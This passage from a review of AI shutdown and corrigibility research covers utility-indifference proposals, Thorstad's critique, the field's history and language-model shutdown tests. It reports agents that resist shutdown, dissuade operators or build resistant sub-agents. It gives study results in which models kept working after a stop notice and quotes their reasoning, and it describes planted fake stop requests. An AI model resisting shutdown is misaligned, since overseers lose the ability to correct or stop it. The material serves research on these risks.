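Q assumes that the agent rejects every update, so the agent plans as if it would keep its original goal. It won't use resources just to disable a button, but it will take the button apart if it can gain by using the parts. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect, and that operators must ensure that disrupting their channels leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

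In addition, the agent loses nothing by refusing only if people tolerate the refusal. If it expects them to cut its power when it refuses, its estimate of Q falls, so it has an incentive to dissuade them. Taylor's agent had the same incentive with the bombs.

To deter the agent from building new agents that resist updates, Hudson adds a penalty larger than anything it could gain by building one. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests that for now the list could consist of training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would not cover writing heavy-machinery software that ignores a stop button, so the designers would again have to foresee which actions to forbid.

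### Ranking safety above the task

An indifferent agent gives up nothing to keep its off switch working. Two proposals published in 2025 would instead have the agent rank obedience above anything it could achieve at its task.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent five separate utility functions in order of importance:

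1. deference, which is 1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off;
2. preserving access to the switch, which falls if the agent changes the probability that the switch works;
3. truthfulness, which is 1 if everything the agent tells people is true and −1 otherwise;
4. caution, which falls as the agent's actions change how well it could pursue a range of other goals;
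5. the ordinary task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅. If the task's utility always lies between −B and B, one of the conditions on the weights is

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

Suppose B is 10 and the weights for deference, truthfulness, caution and the task are 74, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without approval loses 2 × 74 = 148. The most it could gain on the other three is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145, so the agent waits.

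Nayebi studies a version of the off-switch game in which neither the human nor the agent sees everything. He proves that in a single round the agent always waits, leaves the switch as it is, tells the truth, and pursues the task only within those limits. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create others, so he says the design meets all five of the 2015 requirements. If the agent has learned its utility functions or its plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the error.

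These guarantees depend on how well designers define the five functions, including when a switch works, which statements are true, and which other goals the measure of caution should cover. The switch term penalises any difference between the switch's condition and what it would have been had the agent done nothing. An agent that repaired a broken switch would therefore lose utility, although Soares and colleagues wanted agents to repair their safety measures. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

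#### Shutdown as an assistance game

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon reached a similar ranking from the off-switch game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025). Their robot learns what a person wants from her choices. They add a shutdown instruction to her options and ask what her preferences must be like for the robot to obey it.

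Benavoli and colleagues first assume that the human's preference about shutdown doesn't depend on the task, and that her preference about the task doesn't depend on shutdown. The robot's utility is then a value for the task plus a value for shutting down. This brings back the corrigibility paper's dilemma about giving a fixed reward for shutdown. They also use the assumption to prove Thornley's results again.

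They solve this by making the value of shutting down depend on what the person has said. The person wants the robot to stop if she says "shut down" and to carry on if she doesn't. The proposal ranks obeying her infinitely far above the task, so that no task can justify evading the instruction. Such utilities are "non-Archimedean", meaning that no number of small gains ever adds up to the large one. Nayebi's weights are finite, so they need a limit on the value of the task, whereas an infinite gap works for a task of any value.

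Benavoli and colleagues admit that a robot would find this pattern hard to learn from people's choices. Strict priority also revives the problem of obedience "at all costs", because a robot that gave compliance strict priority over its task would abandon the task entirely to reduce its chance of failing to comply by one in a billion.

In Thornley's proposal the agent has incomplete preferences, but Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who has them. If a training procedure makes her choose between two answers that she can't compare, she may choose differently on another day and appear irrational to the robot. The robot then has less reason to defer to her, as in the original off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want training methods to let people say that two options are incomparable.

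### Thorstad's objections

All these proposals assume that shutdown resistance is a hard problem that justifies some sacrifice. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions both whether the problem is hard and whether it justifies sacrifice. He considers only the cases that matter to people who fear an AI catastrophe, in which an agent's actions would lead to humanity's destruction or the permanent ruin of its future and someone asks the agent to stop. He doesn't require that the agent never cause a shutdown request, because an agent heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage one.

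He argues that the case from self-preservation is incomplete because it deals with only one goal at a time. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. He finds the evidence from tests on language models too narrow to settle the matter.

#### What a request changes

Thorstad replies to Thornley's First Theorem by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but would rather drop it once he asks. The theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down, so Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may make that request.

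The shutdown request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer to stop. The request also means that interfering with the button would defy an order. An agent that cares about people's wishes can object to that even if it is indifferent to touching a button nobody has mentioned. It would then violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

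Thornley studied shutdown because training may fail to give agents the right goals. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

This answer has limits, because a sign error led Carey's robot to ignore an instruction to stop. A request changes an agent's plans only if the agent also considers the outcome the person fears to be bad. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show how often agents will fail to meet this condition, so anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe needs a separate reason to expect that failure.

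#### What an agent learns from training

He also examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the right behaviour in the training situations. In a new situation, every reward function that favours shutting down has a counterpart that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the counterpart favours staying on. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

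Thorstad objects that training constrains behaviour in new situations more than the theorem assumes. If the theorem's assumption held, a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino one. Real models learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. The objection is persuasive against the assumption of equal probabilities, though models can also learn the wrong general lesson from training.

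#### The cost in performance

Thorstad also complains that some of the solutions, such as POST, reduce performance. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Likewise, a neutral agent does the best it can for each length of time it might run, but ignores that it could choose a longer one.

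In a grid where the delay button leads to a coin worth 4 instead of 2, a neutral agent presses the button half the time. If that coin were worth 1,000, the agent would still press only half the time, so there is no limit to how much value it can forgo. The usefulness scores in Cullen and colleagues' experiments don't measure this loss, because they compare an agent only with others that run for the same length of time.

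Cullen and colleagues had anticipated the point. They chose their measure because an agent that scored well on total coins would have to prefer longer trajectories, and such an agent may resist shutdown. Pressing the button in their grids delays shutdown, so part of the loss results from the property they want. They also rely on Thornley's argument, which they plan to test, that Neutrality+ agents would be useful in the ordinary sense in an uncertain world.

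But Thorstad's objection also applies to Neutrality+. Suppose a robot can take time off to charge its battery, and its designers count a flat battery as a shutdown. Charging loses one fact whether the robot stops at noon or in the evening, and it makes stopping at noon much less likely. Charging therefore has the same payoffs and probabilities as disabling the button, so the robot doesn't charge.

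## Who worked on indifference, and why attention rose and fell

Thornley and Thorstad, both philosophers, joined the debate about shutdown more than ten years after Armstrong began it. Before then, a handful of people did nearly all the work on utility indifference. A list Holtman gave in a comment on a research contest that opened in 2022 provides a rough idea of how few. It contains seven papers on making an agent indifferent to shutdown or to updates of its reward function. Armstrong wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Holtman three more. Neither of them wrote the seventh, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*.

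The list is incomplete. Holtman included only papers he had read, had not searched the literature thoroughly since 2019, and left out Armstrong and O'Rourke's classification. But including the missing items would mostly add more work by Armstrong.

### Where they worked

Armstrong wrote the first report at FHI and later moved to Aligned AI, an AI safety company. FHI closed in 2024. His co-authors were Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky from MIRI, Orseau from Google DeepMind, and O'Rourke from the Australian National University. No institution had a team that worked mainly on indifference.

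Holtman worked alone. The title page of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* gives his city, Eindhoven, and no employer. On his forum profile, he describes himself as a computing scientist and systems architect doing self-funded research on AI safety. He also helps write technical standards for AI under the name of his own company, and in December 2023 he advertised for research analysts at the AI Standards Lab. His work on standards fits the view he gave during the contest, that the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved and the open problem was how to force developers to use the methods when doing so cost them money.

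MIRI's position changed more. It began by looking for a solution, and its work on the problem later became evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's case against building superintelligent AI. In 2014 MIRI was trying to interest outside researchers in the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recall in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* that they chose it partly because an AI's tendency to protect its goals seemed easy to explain. By 2025 they were writing that corrigibility might matter to researchers "many decades from now", but that today's companies were unlikely to build AI that stayed corrigible as it became superintelligent. In an earlier draft of their book's online material, they gave the intuitions they had gained from this work as the real reason they were so confident that controlling AI is hard.

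Thornley began at Oxford and is now at the National University of Singapore. He has worked with machine learning researchers, first on training small agents and then on testing language models.

### Signs of attention

Interest was highest between 2014 and 2017, when the corrigibility paper, the attempts to repair its formula, the paper on interruptible agents and the classification all came out.

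The interruptible agents paper got the most publicity, through newspaper stories about a "big red button". Yudkowsky complained in his Arbital entry that the media had reported it as if Orseau and Armstrong had solved the general problem of building off switches into AI, although their result covered only agents that could not modify themselves. He added that, as far as he knew, neither had claimed to have solved the problem. The stories show public interest in off switches in 2016, but not much interest in indifference.

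Holtman's list of seven papers has two from 2015, one from 2016, one each from 2019 and 2020, and two from 2021. Three of the last four are Holtman's own, and the other is *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, so the later papers are better evidence of Holtman's persistence than of a growing field.

LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion took place, has a topic page on utility indifference that describes Armstrong's explosives. Its text was last edited on 22 September 2020. A copy of the page from November 2024 lists no posts, and a September 2025 copy of the topic's history shows only one, Gunnar Zarncke's *Trading off Lives*. The page is weak evidence of how much people wrote, since nobody had filed even Armstrong's own posts there, but it suggests that few readers were looking for the subject by that name.

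### Why interest fell after 2017

The people involved mostly attribute the decline to the problem's difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares write that MIRI ran workshops with mathematicians of various kinds, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody came up with "a really good idea". They don't claim to have exhausted the subject, and they think nobody has worked on it nearly as hard as physicists have worked on string theory.

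The dates only partly fit this explanation. Soares and colleagues already knew about both failures of their formula when MIRI released the paper in October 2014, and at first the failures attracted people, prompting Fallenstein's analysis, Taylor's three-sided die and the readers' repairs. Interest fell only after the 2017 classification left bad bets and the neglect of the shutdown mechanism unsolved.

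Holtman rejected the explanation altogether. In his comments on the contest, he wrote that the corrigibility paper "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard". He pointed out that MIRI had proved only that one approach failed. In 2019 he had partly blamed that failure on a model in which nothing in the physical world could modify the agent's decision procedure, but he now thought the main mistake was using a conditional probability where the formula needed a causal counterfactual. He believed that solutions existed, but that people on the forums preferred to argue about proposals in ordinary language and did not read the papers with proofs.

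If Holtman is right, a lack of progress can't explain the lack of interest, because his three papers reported progress and did little to raise interest. However, his agent designs leave the problem of sub-agents open and depend on physical safeguards around the button or terminal, so readers could accept his proofs and still think the problem unsolved. One reader who replied to him took roughly this view, saying it would be "a big deal" if he had solved the version that MIRI had failed to solve, but doubting that the solution applied to real systems.

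The reader's doubt suggests a second explanation, that trained neural networks have no written utility function to adjust. The reader argued that the hard part is how a training procedure produces a particular model, and that a good theoretical utility function is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the obstacle. They describe modern AIs as "grown rather than crafted" and expect an AI trained to be corrigible to pick up a brittle substitute that looks right in training and fails once the AI is more capable.

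Readers of Armstrong's first version had already raised this objection when they asked how he would find the utility function inside a real AI. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning algorithms ignore interruptions without anyone editing a utility function. The objection became more pressing as language models came to dominate the field, but interest in indifference had already fallen by then, so the objection explains the later work better than it explains the decline. Thornley's training method and Hudson's transformation both start from the question of how to reward a learning system.

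FHI's closure in 2024 came too late to cause the decline in indifference research. Armstrong's post on indifference among several agents dates from 2019, and his paper on the pitfalls of learning a reward function from 2020. Still, two people were involved in six of the seven listed papers, so one person's change of job or interests could remove much of the output, and Holtman had turned to standards by the end of 2023. Neither he nor MIRI gives staffing as a reason for the decline. Yudkowsky and Soares do mention money, contrasting the effort on corrigibility with the seven-figure salaries on offer for making AI more capable. They also found it hard to get grantmakers and journal editors to understand the problem, because many saw simple mathematical puzzles and concluded that MIRI expected AI itself to be simple and mathematical.

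### How "corrigibility" changed its meaning

The timing best fits a change in vocabulary. In 2017, Christiano published a post also called *Corrigibility*. He noted that people had often used the word for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off switch, but said he was using it in the broadest possible sense, to mean that an agent helps its users stay informed, stay in control and correct its mistakes. He hoped that an agent trained to do what its users want would learn to be corrigible, because its users would want it to be.

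An agent can fit one of the two meanings without fitting the other. It might ask questions that help people clarify their goals and still resist any change to its own. An indifferent agent would let people change its goal but would have no reason to help them decide what the new goal should be.

The broad meaning of "corrigibility" predates Christiano. Soares and colleagues had already expected a corrigible agent to do more than obey a shutdown button, but their mathematics covered only the button. After 2017, the word could refer to either a theorem about a button or a general attitude that training should produce. Holtman stopped trying to settle the meaning and began to avoid the word in his papers, using it mainly as a keyword for related work.

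MIRI now has its own advocate of the broad meaning, Max Harms, an alignment researcher who proposes corrigibility as an AI's only goal. The idea, as presented in Wilbin's interview with him, recorded in October 2025, is that other goals give an AI reasons to resist shutdown, so an AI without them might remain obedient. Utility indifference, by contrast, keeps the ordinary goal and tries to cancel those reasons. Harms acknowledged that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

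The change in the meaning of "corrigibility" probably did more to keep later readers from finding the formulas than to stop anyone from working on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke had named their 2017 paper after indifference, and anyone searching for work on corrigibility would increasingly find other work. The best explanation for the decline is that by then each repair to the formulas gave up something else, as MIRI describes, and a more inviting version of the subject was available under the name "corrigibility".

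### The shutdown contest

In late 2022, AI Alignment Awards, a project that ran research contests, invited short essays on the shutdown problem, as Soares and colleagues had posed it, and on AI systems that learn unintended goals. The organisers offered prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. They knew of only "a handful of serious attempts" to engage with the two problems, and they aimed the contest mainly at people who had never done such research.

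The contest showed the gap between the small group and mainstream machine learning. One commenter looked up the four senior judges, who included Soares and Wentworth, and found that they had only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference between them. He expected most people in his lab to take the contest as a sign that worries about AI alignment came from people who knew little about machine learning or dismissed academic research. The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about these problems, and that few people had. Holtman offered to join the panel to balance it. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, which he considered a minority opinion by then.

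The organisers extended the deadline to 1 May 2023 and received 118 submissions to the two contests. In July, AI Alignment Awards announced four main prizes for shutdown:

- Thornley won $16,000 for an early version of his theorems and his proposal to train agents with preferential gaps.
- Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for the impossibility proof about sane bets and indifference.
- Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer and two colleagues won $6,000 for a way of using language models to write tests of other language models.
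- Elliot Nelson won $6,000 for a proposal to make shutdown informative. An agent unsure of its true objective would expect its overseers to correct its beliefs after shutdown and then put it back to work, so it would have a reason to stop.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, gave $75,000 to support the shutdown contest, which awarded four prizes totaling $39,000. None went to a new indifference formula. Snyder's entry came closest, with a proof of what such a formula could not do. Soares, one of the judges, expected the proof to help sort proposals, since anyone proposing a new formula would have to say which of the proof's two conditions the agent gives up.

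Other researchers soon returned to the problem that MIRI had posed. Wentworth and Lorell wrote *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* to get past the barriers in what they called MIRI's "old work". In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Pamela Robinson argued that an AI whose goal is its own shutdown could act as a trip wire, because its attempts to get shut down would alert people to dangerous capabilities. Conitzer, at Carnegie Mellon University, took up a similar idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) and asked under what conditions it would be wise. Hudson's paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and by then the subject had reached the audience that the contest's critics said it was missing.

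### Shutdown tests on language models

Perez and his colleagues took a different approach. They had language models generate 154 sets of test questions, and found that models trained on human ratings expressed a greater desire to avoid shutdown than models without that training. These tests measured what models say about shutdown, while later ones measured how models act.

The best-known study of whether models resist shutdown is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thorstad calls it the most comprehensive assessment so far. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that moving on to the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

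How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply even if it interfered with their task, Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

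Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, suspected that models resisted shutdown because they were confused. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would erase them and let a more capable system replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after being told that.

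A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* quoted an account of what the researchers found in the models' written reasoning. In some cases the model wrote that it could not finish the maths problems if it was shut down, so it should prevent the shutdown. In others it wrote that the situation seemed so artificial that the shutdown might be the real puzzle.

The finding is good evidence against a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on one, and the first line of reasoning has the same form as his chess robot example. The DeepMind result does show that these models were not very firmly committed to finishing their task. A clear instruction was enough to override that goal, so nobody had to compensate them for stopping.

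Thorstad adds that none of the tasks involved serious harm, that the whole result comes from one kind of task, and that the resistance that remained under clearer prompts came mostly from Grok 4. His caution about a single study was reasonable at the time, but a much larger test has since appeared.

#### ShutdownMod

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven models on many kinds of work. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at some point, and inserted a request to stop. The model being tested then had to respond as if it had been doing the work itself. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from real conversations between developers and a coding assistant. Using six versions of the request and ten cutoff points in each recording,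 the researchers collected 63,000 responses.

They also gave the models a way to check a digital signature on the request. Without that check, a model that ignores a request may be disobeying its operator or sensibly ignoring a stranger. Holtman had proposed signed messages for a related reason in 2019.

With the signature check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on the software bugs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developers' conversations. The next table shows how much the check mattered on the command-line tasks. Its last column comes from a separate test without signatures, in which the researchers hid an unauthorised stop request in 32 files or query results, and the model should have carried on.

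| Model | Non-compliance with the check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

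The models that were quickest to obey genuine but unsigned requests to stop were also the easiest to stop with a planted request. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it could not verify them, and none when it could. Much of what looks like resistance in such tests is therefore doubt about who is asking. In 2015, Armstrong had wanted a similar distinction between authorised and unauthorised changes of goal.

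Doubt does not explain all of the non-compliant responses. On the developers' conversations, 61% of them came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. That is still fewer than 1 in 100 of all responses, and some are less serious than they sound. In about a fifth of the non-compliant responses there, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, while in about a quarter it said that the task came first. On the software bugs, the most common finding was that the model gave no reason, and Biyani and colleagues warn that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual motives.

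#### What the tests revived

Thorstad divides the literature into a risk strand, which uses the shutdown problem to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an alignment strand, which looks for ways to solve the problem. Tests on language models have mostly contributed to the risk strand. They made the shutdown problem concrete for people who would not have read a theorem about it. Biyani and colleagues cite the corrigibility paper among the theories that predict resistance.

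They did much less for indifference. Both sets of tests measure whether a model stops after an order, but the compensation term was meant to remove an agent's reasons for preventing or causing such an order. Hudson's monitor and Cullen and colleagues' prompts about an overseer come closer to testing that, but both test alternatives to indifference. Biyani and colleagues intend their method to let developers compare ways of making models stop, but they tested seven ordinary commercial and open-weight models, and no one had adjusted those models' goals to make them indifferent.
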